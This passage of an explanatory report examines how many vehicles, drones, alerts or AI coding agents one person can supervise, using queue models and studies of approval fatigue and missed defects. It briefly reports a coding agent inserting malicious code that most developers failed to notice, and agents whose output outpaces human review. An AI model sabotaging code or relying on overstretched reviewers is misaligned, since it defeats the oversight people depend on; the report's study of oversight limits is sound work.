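The handover moves work to other staff, who should also be counted. Suppose each of five cars needs a remote driver every ten minutes, as often as cars made the longer stops in the experiment, and each intervention takes 161 seconds. The cars then need 805 seconds of driving every ten minutes, which keeps about 1.3 drivers busy. Including the person who watches, that makes 2.3 people for five cars, or about two cars per person. If each car needed help only once an hour, the five cars would occupy 1.2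 people, including the watcher.

Operators also struggle when two vehicles need them at once. Nickerson and Skiena considered three vehicles that can drive themselves except at traffic circles, where an operator has to take over. If the vehicles follow the same route and control their own speed, a planner can space them so that no two are in a circle at the same time. If their routes differ, the planning problem becomes NP-complete, so no known method always finds the best spacing quickly as the number of vehicles grows. If surrounding traffic can speed the vehicles up or slow them down, the planned gaps may close, and the safe choice is to send them through the city one at a time.

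All this becomes much easier if the vehicles can pull over. Each one stops before the circle and waits until the operator is free. The car is delayed by a minute or two, but the operator no longer has to respond within seconds. The ship studies found that extra time was the most useful thing for operators.

### Answering requests

If vehicles can stop and wait, nobody has to watch them continuously, and one operator can just answer their requests for help. The number of vehicles she can cover then depends on how often they send requests. The table uses 161 seconds per intervention.

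| Each vehicle needs help | Vehicles that would take up all of one operator's time |
|---|---|
| Every 10 minutes | 4 |
| Every hour | 22 |
| Every 10 hours | 224 |

These numbers are upper limits, because requests don't arrive evenly and a real operator needs slack. If a power cut turns off the traffic lights across a district, every car there may need help in the same few minutes, and the average request rate doesn't reflect that.

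By this arithmetic, a company can double the number of vehicles per operator by halving the number of requests. A count of requests doesn't show whether the company did this by improving the software, so that the cars get into difficulty less often, or by making it slower to ask for help. The count can also be low because the software is bad at recognizing when it is in trouble.

Cheng and colleagues distinguish two cases for ships. If the ship's software detects that it can't handle a situation, it alerts the operator. If it fails without detecting this, the operator has to notice the failure from what she can observe. Suppose an autonomous ferry fails to detect a kayak in its path and so sends no alert. An operator watching the ferry's camera might see the kayak, although she would be less likely to see it in time if she were watching three ferries. An operator who only answers requests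 would have no chance of seeing it, and the company's records would show that she answered every request promptly.

Nickerson and Skiena describe an intermediate arrangement in which the operator checks each vehicle briefly from time to time. This catches some silent failures, but slowly. If she looks at each of 100 cars for five seconds, a round takes more than eight minutes, and a car that goes wrong will go unchecked for about four minutes on average. That may be fast enough for a delivery van parked across a driveway, but it would be too slow to save the kayaker.

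### Ratios in service and in law

Commercial ratios are hard to interpret because an operator may be watching cars or only answering their requests for help. If a robotaxi company reported forty cars per operator, its operators would almost certainly be answering requests, since nobody in the Coventry experiment watched more than nine. To judge the figure, a regulator would need to know how many of the cars were on the road at once, how often they requested help, and how many other staff dealt with problems.

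Delivery drones come closest to having a published experiment that supports a high ratio. In that experiment, Wing's pilots had about 76 drones in the air. No drone failed, so the result supports the ratio for normal operations but not for catching faults. Without a waiver, US rules limit each pilot to one small drone no matter how much of the flying the software does, though the studies suggest that the software's share of the flying matters more than the number of drones.

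For ships, the International Maritime Organization, the UN body that regulates shipping, planned a voluntary code for autonomous vessels in 2026 and a mandatory one in 2032. Under its principles, a human master remains responsible for even a fully autonomous vessel and must have the means to intervene when necessary. One master may oversee several ships. The means to intervene could be as little as a button in a control room. Experiments by Veitch and colleagues suggest that whether the master can use it in time depends on how many other ships she is overseeing and how many seconds remain.

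Existing remote centres for ships provide little evidence about what ratio is safe. Splash247's *Seafar starts up Germany’s first remote-controlled inland waterway shipping centre* reports that one in Duisburg began its test phase with five inland vessels and three workplaces for skippers. These figures don't give a supervision ratio, because captains there navigate the vessels from shore rather than supervise ships that navigate themselves. Seafar, which operates the centre, presents remote control as a way to cope with a shortage of skilled workers.

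The five-car figure is the most likely to become a staffing rule. Innovate UK, a government funding body, paid for the Coventry experiment as part of a project on automated vehicles in Solihull and Coventry. Bogg and Birrell declared the funding as a potential competing interest. According to Rogerson, the next phase will put remote control systems for automated vehicles into service in Solihull. A manager there could cite a controlled experiment to justify assigning five vehicles to each operator, but only if other people were on standby to drive.

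## What happens to each decision when more arrive per minute?

A staffing rule of five cars per operator treats all cars as equal work. But ten drones that each need one decision an hour demand less of an operator than a single drone that needs one every minute. Her load depends on how often decisions reach her and how long each one takes:

load = decisions per minute × minutes per decision

If each decision takes half a minute, the ten quiet drones take up 8 per cent of her time and the busy one takes up 50 per cent. Load equals utilization as long as she keeps up, but load can exceed 100 per cent when work arrives faster than she can do it.

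In a NASA simulation of food deliveries, pilots' workload varied even though each always supervised 12 drones. Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson, in *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, analysed ten pilots who had to reroute two or four drones at a time around temporary no-fly zones. From the pilots' actions, the researchers predicted whether each workload rating would fall above or below the median. They were right 64 to 76 per cent of the time, compared with about half by guessing. The most useful predictors were how many new routes a pilot sent and how long the first one took. The number of drones affected helped to predict only one of the four ratings. The evidence is modest because there were only ten pilots, and they had to dictate their commands to a researcher. It also concerns how hard the work felt, not how well the pilots did it.

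### One operator and a queue

Suppose each decision takes 30 seconds on average. In the queue model that explains why waits climb well before an operator is fully busy, the wait plus the decision itself comes to:

average time from request to answer = average time per decision / (1 − load)

| Requests per minute | Load | Average time from request to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60 seconds |
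| 1.4 | 70% | 100 seconds |
| 1.8 | 90% | 300 seconds |
| 2 or more | 100% or more | Grows without limit |

When requests arrive faster than the operator's limit of 2 a minute, the backlog can build slowly. At 2.2 a minute, it grows by about 12 requests an hour, so a request that arrives after the first hour waits about six minutes. By the end of an eight-hour shift, the wait is about 48 minutes. A 15-minute experiment might not show that the operator can't keep up.

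The model assumes that requests arrive independently, that most decisions are short and a few are long, and that the operator works at a steady speed without breaks. It also assumes that every request waits its turn, however long that takes. If every decision took exactly 30 seconds, requests would spend half as long in the queue, and at 1.8 requests a minute the average answer would come after 165 seconds.

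In practice, requests often come in bursts, which makes things worse. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026), a paper on software that watches computer networks for intrusions, attributes the most serious failures to sudden surges in alerts, not to the usual background rate. Suppose an operator can answer two requests a minute and 20 extra requests arrive at once. If she normally gets one a minute, she clears the backlog in about 20 minutes. If she normally gets 1.8, she has room for only one extra request every five minutes, so the same burst takes her about 100 minutes.

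One decision can also lead to another. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a model by US Navy researchers in which one person uses drones to defend an oil platform. After identifying a vessel as an enemy, the operator must also assign a drone to attack it, and some tasks return to a queue they had left. If one answer in five produced another request, 1.4 requests a minute would become 1.75, and the average time to an answer would rise from 100 to 240 seconds.

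### Keeping up by checking less

The operator in the queue model spends 30 seconds on each decision no matter how many are waiting, but a real operator can hurry. The table shows how fast she would have to decide to keep the average answer time at 60 seconds.

| Requests per minute | Average time she can spend on each decision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30 seconds |
| 2 | 20 seconds |
| 3 | 15 seconds |
| 6 | about 9 seconds |
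| 12 | about 5 seconds |

A manager who tracked only response times would see a one-minute average in every row, although by the last row the operator spent a sixth of the original time on each decision.

The effect of spending less time on each decision depends on how accuracy grows with time. *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* (2010), a mathematical study, models accuracy as an S-shaped curve that rises slowly in the first few seconds, then quickly, then slowly again. In the model, decisions also lose value while they wait in the queue.

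With such a curve, giving every request equal time can be a poor choice. Suppose an operator has 500 seconds for 100 requests, and she detects 10 per cent of faults when she spends 5 seconds on a request but 60 per cent when she spends 10. She finds 10 per cent of the faults if she spends 5 seconds on every request, and 30 per cent if she spends 10 seconds on each of half the requests and ignores the rest.

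In *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* (2022), the operator can check a task quickly or thoroughly, or skip it to keep the queue from growing forever. According to the paper, the designer would ideally limit arrivals so that skipping never becomes the best choice. In veto mode, when the operator skips a request, the action goes ahead unchecked.

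Most experiments on supervising drones and robots vary the number of vehicles, so they can't separate the effect of more decisions from the effect of more things to watch. Cummings and Mitchell's strike-drone experiment is an exception because it changed only the number of unexpected events. Participants wrongly destroyed more withdrawn targets in the busier session, but that session may also have contained more such targets.

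### Reminders and warnings in clinics

Medicine has much larger records of people answering prompts from software. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed about 1.27 million reminders that 112 clinicians in and around New York received between 2010 and mid-2013. The reminders recommended care such as vaccinations, cancer screening and tests for people with diabetes, and usually appeared when the clinician opened a patient's record.

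The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. Clinicians who received more than that accepted 15.8 per cent of their reminders, and those who received fewer accepted 26.7 per cent. After adjustment for other differences, including how ill the patients were, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30 per cent lower chance that a clinician would accept any given reminder.

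Suppose a clinician who sees two reminders per visit accepts 30 per cent of them, or 0.6 per visit. If her acceptance rate fell by 30 per cent of its previous value with each extra reminder, she would accept 0.63 per visit with three reminders, 0.59 with four and 0.51 with five, so the fourth reminder would reduce the total she accepted. This is only an illustration, because the researchers compared different clinicians and didn't add reminders to anyone's screen.

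A lower acceptance rate also doesn't prove that clinicians checked less carefully. They may have been right to reject a reminder, and a fourth reminder may be less useful than the first. Over a quarter of the reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Acceptance fell by 10 per cent for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats.

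Some findings don't fit a simple account of overload. Clinicians with more patients or more visits per year were no less likely to accept reminders, and those who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders. Ancker and colleagues also cite earlier research that found no link between alert volume and the share of alerts that clinicians rejected. Visits per year are a poor measure of pressure, though, since a clinician who works more days can have more visits without making more decisions in each one.

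Ancker and colleagues tested another explanation, that people stop responding to a prompt once they are used to it. Responses peaked early and then fell for only one of six new reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season.

The same software issued warnings about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician received about a thousand a year, and clinicians accepted fewer than 1 per cent. Either nearly all of the warnings were irrelevant or the clinicians had stopped treating them as a check, and a hospital can't determine which from acceptance rates.

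Ancker and colleagues also describe Baseman and colleagues' randomized trial of public health messages, in which each additional message per week cut the odds of remembering a message's content by 41 per cent. For someone with an even chance of remembering, that would lower the chance to about 37 per cent. Randomization makes this better evidence of cause, but the trial tested memory, not the quality of decisions.

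Hospital studies mostly agree that more alerts cause trouble. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and rejected more alerts than nurses who received fewer than 10. That study relied partly on the nurses' own reports and compared the nurses at a single point in time. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts from wearable patient monitors, 30 of which found mainly negative effects. Staff adapted by ignoring alarms and sometimes switching them off.

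### How many alerts security analysts face

Security analysts investigate alerts about possible attacks on their companies' computers. The software produces far more alerts than anyone can read, because its designers prefer false alarms to missed attacks. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) attributes alert fatigue to the conflict between that preference and analysts' limited time.

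*From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI in security work, says that no standard benchmark exists for alert volume and that reports range from a few hundred alerts a day to well over ten thousand. It also cites a median of about 100 a day, which is below that whole range. The figures probably differ partly because some sources count raw alerts and others count only those left after filtering. At the security centre described in *SherAgent* (2026), software reduces thousands of raw alerts a day to hundreds that people still have to investigate.

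The paper's user study found that analysts need 10 to 20 minutes for each high-severity alert. Suppose the centre has 300 such alerts a day and each takes 15 minutes. An alert would arrive about every five minutes, over three times the rate one analyst could handle, so three analysts on duty round the clock would still fall behind. If a single analyst had to clear all 300 in an eight-hour shift, she would have about a minute and a half for each.

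Analysts can't easily make up the difference by relying on past cases, since more than half of the 596 alerts that the researchers examined were of a kind that had not occurred before. The estimate of time per alert may be somewhat high, because it comes from *SherAgent*'s own study and the paper presents a tool for automating these investigations. These papers show that the volume of work puts analysts under pressure to check less, but they don't measure how many attacks analysts miss as the volume grows.

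### Aircraft per controller

Air traffic control has rules about how much one person should handle. Each team of controllers looks after a block of airspace called a sector, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives each sector a number of aircraft above which staff receive a warning. Under a method it introduced in 1995, the FAA derived that number from seconds of work. According to Hanson, Gulding and Afshar, in *Analyzing the Operational Capacity Effects of the Monitor Alert Paramater (MAP)*, it assumed that each aircraft needs 36 seconds of a controller's time, or 0.6 minutes:

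aircraft limit = average minutes in the sector / 0.6

If aircraft take six minutes to cross a sector and each needs 36 seconds of the controller's time, the limit is 10. This is Olsen and Wood's fan-out formula, with the crossing as activity time and the 36 seconds as interaction time. The FAA capped the basic limit at 18, and local staff could raise or lower it by three.

Taken literally, the formula leaves no spare time, because ten aircraft that each need 0.6 minutes of work in six minutes add up to a load of 100 per cent. Controllers need less spare time than the queue model implies, because flight plans make traffic more predictable than random requests, but they still need some.

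Hanson and colleagues also criticize the use of 36 seconds for every sector. Aircraft need more attention where two streams of traffic merge, and less where they all fly in the same direction at the same height. The crossing time was also hard to estimate. In one sector near Miami, it averaged 15.5 minutes over the day but differed from that by as much as 7.6 minutes in a single hour. Without the cap, the choice of hour could have changed the limit by more than 12 aircraft.

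The formula also ignores the work of keeping aircraft apart. Welch, Andrews and colleagues (2007), in *Macroscopic Workload Model for Estimating En Route Sector Capacity*, calculate a controller's load by multiplying the rate of each kind of task by the time it takes and adding the results. Some tasks recur regardless of traffic, some come with each aircraft, and some arise when two aircraft are on course to pass too close together. The number of these conflicts grows roughly with the square of the traffic.

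The figures for a typical sector give a load of about 35 per cent with 8 aircraft and about 80 per cent with 16. Handling conflicts accounts for most of the difference, rising from about 10 to 38 per cent of the controller's time. In earlier simulations, controllers considered a sector full at a load of about 80 per cent. An operator who had to keep drones apart would face the same steep rise in load.

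The FAA has since abandoned the 36-second formula. In *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* (2018), it announced that from 28 February 2019 it would use a model of controllers' workload developed with the research organization MITRE. It explained that flight time didn't reflect how complex a sector's traffic was.

The current rule, FAA's *Monitor Alert Parameter*, describes the limit as a trigger that warns staff when a sector's efficiency may suffer, and lets them adjust it for conditions such as storms. It doesn't give a number of seconds per aircraft or a maximum number of aircraft. The latest change to the order containing the rule took effect on 9 July 2026, according to AVweb's *FAA Makes Contract Tower Hiring Path Permanent*, and FAA's *Explanation of Changes* does not list the rule among the revised parts.

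The United States doesn't strictly cap the number of aircraft per controller. When forecast traffic exceeds the limit, staff can accept the traffic for a short time, split the sector, add a controller or delay flights. They have time to choose because the rule requires them to look at least an hour ahead. Operators of drones or software agents often get no such warning.

Europe's method leaves controllers time to monitor. According to Russo's *Determining Sector Capacity*, a presentation by the air traffic organization EUROCONTROL, a sector reaches capacity when countable tasks take up 42 minutes of a controller's hour, the same 70 per cent as in the missile experiment. The other 18 minutes are for work that a simulation can't count as separate events, such as general monitoring of the radar screen. During this time, a controller is also most likely to notice a problem that hasn't triggered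 an alert.

### When too little happens

An operator with too little to do may also miss things. *Predicting Locomotive Crew Performance in Rail Operations with Human and Automation Assistance* (Nneji, Cummings and Stimpson) cites earlier studies that associated utilization below 30 per cent with boredom, distraction and poor performance. Using observations from two rides and interviews with experts, the researchers estimated that an engineer driving a freight train alone for five hours would be busy 37 per cent of the time on average. Estimated utilization ranged from 18 to 78 per cent between ten-minute periods, and was below 30 per cent for 80 minutes and above 70 per cent for 20. The researchers didn't test whether engineers noticed less during the quiet periods.

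Many researchers picture performance as a curve that peaks in the middle. They usually cite the Yerkes-Dodson law from psychology, which holds that performance improves with arousal up to a point and then declines. Arousal is how alert or stimulated a person is, which is different from the share of time she is busy. She can be bored while handling a steady stream of easy requests, or tense while watching a screen on which nothing happens.

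Mathematical models often assume this curve. *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue* (2009) assumes that an operator's speed depends on how busy she has recently been, and calculates the highest rate of tasks she can sustain. The survey *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019) describes a simple way to reach such a maximum, by giving the operator a new task only when her recent utilization is below a threshold. This is useful if requests can wait, but in veto mode, holding a request back uses up the time the operator has to stop the action.

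These models assume the curve, so they are not evidence that it exists. They may also understate the harm. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) assumes that too much or too little work slows the operator's perception and movement but does not change the time she needs to decide. That assumption would not fit clinicians who dismiss warnings without reading them.

To test whether a moderate load is best, researchers would have to give people the same job at three or more levels of load and measure what they miss. The Coventry experiment comes closest among those on remote vehicles, because awareness peaked at five cars, but it was small and its trials were short. In the ship experiment, a longer wait before an emergency made little difference. The evidence that overload makes supervision worse is therefore much stronger than the evidence that underload does, and neither experiment supports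 30 per cent as a general threshold.

Adding agents to fill the quiet periods is also risky because it increases the load in the busy ones. If the freight engineer supervised a second identical train and both were busy at the same times, the load would rise to 36 per cent in the quietest ten minutes and 156 per cent in the busiest.

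## How many AI software agents can one person keep track of?

A coding agent is an AI program that takes a task such as fixing a bug, edits the code, runs tests and returns finished work, often after many minutes without instruction. Software developers have little to do while an agent works, so they start another on a different task. Much of the 2026 research on people supervising AI agents therefore concerns developers.

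### How many agents developers run

In June 2026, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers and researchers from their own organization for *ParallelPilot*, all of whom regularly ran several agents at once. Eight of the 14 usually ran three agents. Most participants' personal maximum was between three and eight, though one had sent small, separate jobs to 20 agents in the cloud. On average, the participants estimated that they did 45 per cent of their coding with several agents, 49 per cent with one, and 6 per cent without AI.

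These numbers count the agents people started, and all 14 said keeping track of them was a burden. They sometimes came back to an agent and found it had been waiting for an answer. The events they missed most were errors and requests for clarification, which needed an immediate response. Most of the waiting in the strike-drone experiment also happened because nobody had noticed a problem.

One person had forgotten the first agent's instructions by the time the second was running. Another found that when two agents did overlapping work, reconciling their changes took longer than doing the tasks one after the other. Fan-out formulas assume that agents work independently, but coding agents can do so only if their tasks are independent. Eleven of the 14 divided the work so that no two agents would touch the same code, so a project's structure can limit the number of agents before the developer's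 attention does.

### A tool that added one agent

Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, a tool for supervising coding agents, and tested it in August 2026 with 16 developers, most of whom were fairly new to running agents in parallel. Each developer had two 20-minute sessions, each with six small programming jobs, called tickets. They used GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding agent, alone in one session and with ParallelPilot in the other. ParallelPilot worked out which tickets depended on one another, proposed a plan and showed every agent on a single dashboard. An agent's card blinked if the agent stalled, hit an error or asked a question.

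| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents they expected to supervise comfortably in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed them (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Succeeded in redirecting agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

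Throughput rose by 63 per cent, and the peak number of agents rose by about one. The small rises in the last two rows were not statistically significant.

The experiment doesn't measure how many agents these people could have handled. The tool's default plan used three agents, so the average peak of 3.25 may partly reflect the default. In each set of tickets, two changed the same file and two others had to be done in order, so a participant who never ran either pair at the same time could have at most four agents working. This is task saturation, as in the mazes where only a few robots could reach the unexplored area.

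The 63 per cent is also uncertain. Fourteen of the 16 finished every ticket with the tool, so the gain might have been larger with more tickets. Six of the eight people who used the tool first said they later applied what they had learned to the session without it, which would also shrink the difference. But only the session with the tool began with a short video on supervising agents in parallel, and that advice may have helped as much as the software.

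The ratings for control suggest that knowing when an agent needs help is different from knowing what to do about it. Some participants said the tool had taken over the checking and note-taking they normally used to keep track of the work. One described this as "giving up my internal representation". When asked which session had made the agents' output easier to verify, nine people saw no difference, four chose the one with the tool and three chose the one without.

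The 63 per cent gain is in the speed of producing code that nobody had to review. The researchers checked that completed tickets corresponded to real changes, but they did not measure whether participants would have caught mistakes.

### Agents write faster than people read

A developer who did review everything would soon fall behind. Long and colleagues take their figure for the agents' speed from *TraceLab*, a 2026 study of coding agents, which found that they produce between 33.9 and 46.8 tokens a second. A token is a piece of text, equal to about three quarters of an English word. For people, they use a 2019 review by Marc Brysbaert, which put the average adult's silent reading speed at 238 words a minute:

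238 words a minute / 60 / 0.75 = about 5.3 tokens a second

One agent writes six to nine times as fast as a person reads, so three agents writing at once produce roughly twenty or more times as much text as one person can read in the same time.

For finished code, they cite a blog post by Blake Crosley, who says agents write 140 to 200 lines a minute while a focused person reads 20 to 40. Crosley puts the ratio of writing speed to reading speed at between five and seven, but his ranges give ratios from 3.5 to 10.

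These ratios are a rough guide. Brysbaert's figure is for English non-fiction, not for code or error logs. Agents also write nothing while they wait for tests to run, and a developer doesn't need to read everything an agent writes while working toward an answer.

The amount of text matters more than the speed. Long and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic, maker of the coding agent Claude Code, of about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output per task. Reading that much takes over 13 minutes at 238 words a minute, so if three agents each finished a task, the developer would have about 40 minutes of reading. She can avoid most of it by relying on tests and summaries, but then she will catch only the errors they reveal.

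### Missing defects in one agent's work

People miss many errors even when they supervise one agent and have time to check. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it contained a planted defect but passed the checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

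In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the balance should then have been zero, while rerunning the supplied example might not have exposed it.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 such silent defects, or 39 per cent. The table shows the 71 cases at each of the steps that led to most of these fixes.

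| What the participant did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check. They most often failed by checking something irrelevant to the defect, such as by asking the agent to look over its own code or running the same example again. In five cases, the evidence of the defect was on the screen, but the participant did not understand it.

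In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, the participant rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. A manager would therefore learn little by asking developers whether they had checked an agent's work properly.

Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to the share fixed.

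The 39 per cent depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, because the share that people fixed ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another. The figure may also overstate how well people do at work. Two thirds of the tasks contained a defect, which is enough to make participants suspicious. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 per cent. One said that a surprise failure had made them suspect a trap. But the tasks were low-stakes exercises, and some participants said they would have checked more carefully if the work had mattered.

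Suspicion after a visible failure may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct answer came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the general difficulty of watching for rare faults.

Developers also miss deliberate sabotage. Long and colleagues describe an experiment by Ye and colleagues in which 94 per cent of more than 100 developers failed to notice that their coding agent had inserted malicious code. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56 per cent accepted the code.

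### Three tasks at once

Few researchers have measured errors when one person runs several agents at once. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company each ran three tasks at the same time with an agent that operates a web browser. The tasks were to put a pizza in a shopping cart, collect tuna recipes, and calculate what a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

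Of the 31 attempts that finished, 16 gave a wrong result, including ten of the twelve for the aquarium. The most common mistake there, which happened to six people, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

The experiment had no condition in which people ran one task at a time, so it doesn't show that multitasking caused the errors. The agent also made many mistakes, and a person who caught one could not always get the agent to correct it.

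In a second experiment, 12 people judged whether the agent's finished answers were right, using three kinds of summary. They recognized 39 per cent of wrong answers from a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent from text with links to the evidence, and 65 per cent from a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They took longest with the list, at about nine minutes per wrong answer. People often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable. Each kind of summary came with different questions, so differences in question difficulty may partly explain the results.

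Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an improved display based on that list and tested it with another 12 people. Participants found errors faster than with the original display, but their accuracy was not meaningfully better, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the answer was right. A better display might therefore let a person get through more agents' work without catching a larger share of the mistakes.

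*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) comes closest to measuring what share of an agent team's errors one person catches. One person worked with a lead agent and a group of other agents on X-ray experiments, and detected 12 per cent of that group's errors in each of the first two experiments and 26 per cent in the third. These percentages appear to come from a record of corrected errors, which would leave out any that nobody noticed, so the person's true share was probably lower.

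The agents caught many of the errors, often by reading code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. A person who catches only a small share of the errors may therefore still be doing the most useful part of the work, if those few are serious scientific mistakes and the agents catch the programming ones.

No published experiment appears to have given people different numbers of AI agents and counted the errors they caught. ParallelPilot's testers varied how many agents they ran but did not have to look for errors, and the Python programmers, who did have to, had only one agent. Until someone runs such an experiment, any claim that a developer can properly supervise five agents, or 20, is a guess about how well she would check their work.

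### How developers review in practice

Developers rarely watch an agent while it works. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked at the researchers' own company. Most never read an agent's reasoning as it worked, and the rest skimmed it. They usually gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, so there was little to watch.

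They relied on reviewing the result, and they had developed shortcuts. Some treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, or passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Anyone who relied on the tests would have missed the silent defects in the Python experiment.

Other participants were stricter. One read and approved every line of serious work, and some who let agents run freely on prototypes were more careful with code that other systems depended on. Reviewing took longer because they had not written the code themselves. If they asked for a correction, they felt they had to reread everything in case the agent had changed other parts, so a task that needed two corrections could take three reviews.

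Review may also get harder over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who supervise agents for long periods lose the skills the job requires because they practise them less. They want companies to rotate supervisors and to design agents that make people stop and think at important points. Their position paper draws largely on research into other kinds of automation, so it does not show how quickly developers lose these skills. If developers do lose them, each review will take longer or catch less, and each developer will be able to supervise fewer agents.

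### Review when output doubles

Developers submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague can review before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company that required its developers to double their output. As AI came to write about 90 per cent of the company's pull requests, their number grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

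People reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, while an AI program reviewed 84 per cent, up from about 19 per cent. The researchers concluded that the company had kept up by bypassing human reviewers, not by having them review faster. If the percentages cover the same period as the growth in pull requests, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed stable, and so did the share they later reverted (undid). The stable revert rate is mildly reassuring, because developers would probably have reverted a larger share of the extra code if it had broken things often and obviously.

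Neither rate shows that the code was as good as before. As the researchers point out, the merge rate is a weak measure of quality once review becomes lenient or automated, because pull requests are then easier to merge. A revert happens only if somebody notices a problem and chooses to undo the whole change. If a program ignores refunds, like the one in the Python experiment, nobody reverts the change until a customer complains, and a developer may then fix the fault in a new pull request, which would not count as a revert.

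The reviews that people still did were not obviously careless. After adjusting for size, AI-written pull requests drew about 9 per cent more human comments than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, and took about 20 per cent longer to go from the first human review to merging.

Public code shows a similar decline in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measures how often someone other than the author reviewed pull requests from 224 organizations. The rate was lowest for developers the paper calls fleet operators, and fell below 30 per cent. Among projects that were active throughout, it fell less, to about 40 per cent. Comments per thousand lines of code fell for every kind of pull request.

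This doesn't prove that running a fleet causes people to skip reviews. The rate for fleet operators was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, when the researchers' methods detected no AI-written pull requests. The measure also leaves out any checking fleet operators did on their own agents' work before submitting it.

### Approving an agent's requests

Developers may have to approve individual steps as well as review finished work. In approval mode, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve.

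Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's requests for permission. That figure can't show whether users read the requests. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, someone who judged every request perfectly would approve 99.9 per cent, and someone who approved without reading would approve 100 per cent.

A better test includes requests that people should refuse. The company Hyrax reports on its blog that, in such a test by Anthropic, testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 per cent), while an automatic classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). The share that testers blocked fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent once they had answered 50 or more requests, while the classifier's share stayed the same.

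Hyrax treats the decline as a direct measurement of fatigue, but long sessions may also differ from short ones in other ways, such as the kind of work or the person doing it. Anthropic has an interest in the result too, because it used its comparison with manual review to justify making auto mode the default for many customers. Auto mode replaces most of these requests with automatic decisions. But even the early figure of 17 per cent means that people let through about five dangerous commands in six.

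According to Hyrax, users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work. Plans come up less often than permission requests and give more information about what the agent will do, so reviewing them may be a better use of a person's attention. However, a rejection may only mean that the user wants something different, and a good plan doesn't prevent a bad command later.

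If people grow careless as they answer more permission requests, running more agents makes this happen sooner. One agent that asks for permission ten times an hour takes five hours to make 50 requests, while five such agents take one hour.

### Applying the fan-out formula

The fan-out formula (neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one) can be applied to coding agents if neglect time is the time an agent runs and interaction time is the time the developer spends reviewing its work. The figures below are invented to show how the formula behaves. The last column shows how much of the agents' work the developer could review in an eight-hour day if she did nothing else.

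| Agent runs alone for | Review takes | Fan-out | Agent hours reviewed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 minutes | 7 | 48 |
| 8 hours | 10 minutes | 49 | 384 |
| 8 hours | 80 minutes | 7 | 48 |
| 8 hours | 4 hours | 3 | 16 |

Longer runs let one person supervise more agents only if review time grows more slowly than running time. If an agent works eight times as long and its work takes eight times as long to review, the number of agents stays at seven. If the longer job is also harder to understand, so that each hour of the agent's work needs 30 minutes of review instead of ten, the number drops to three.

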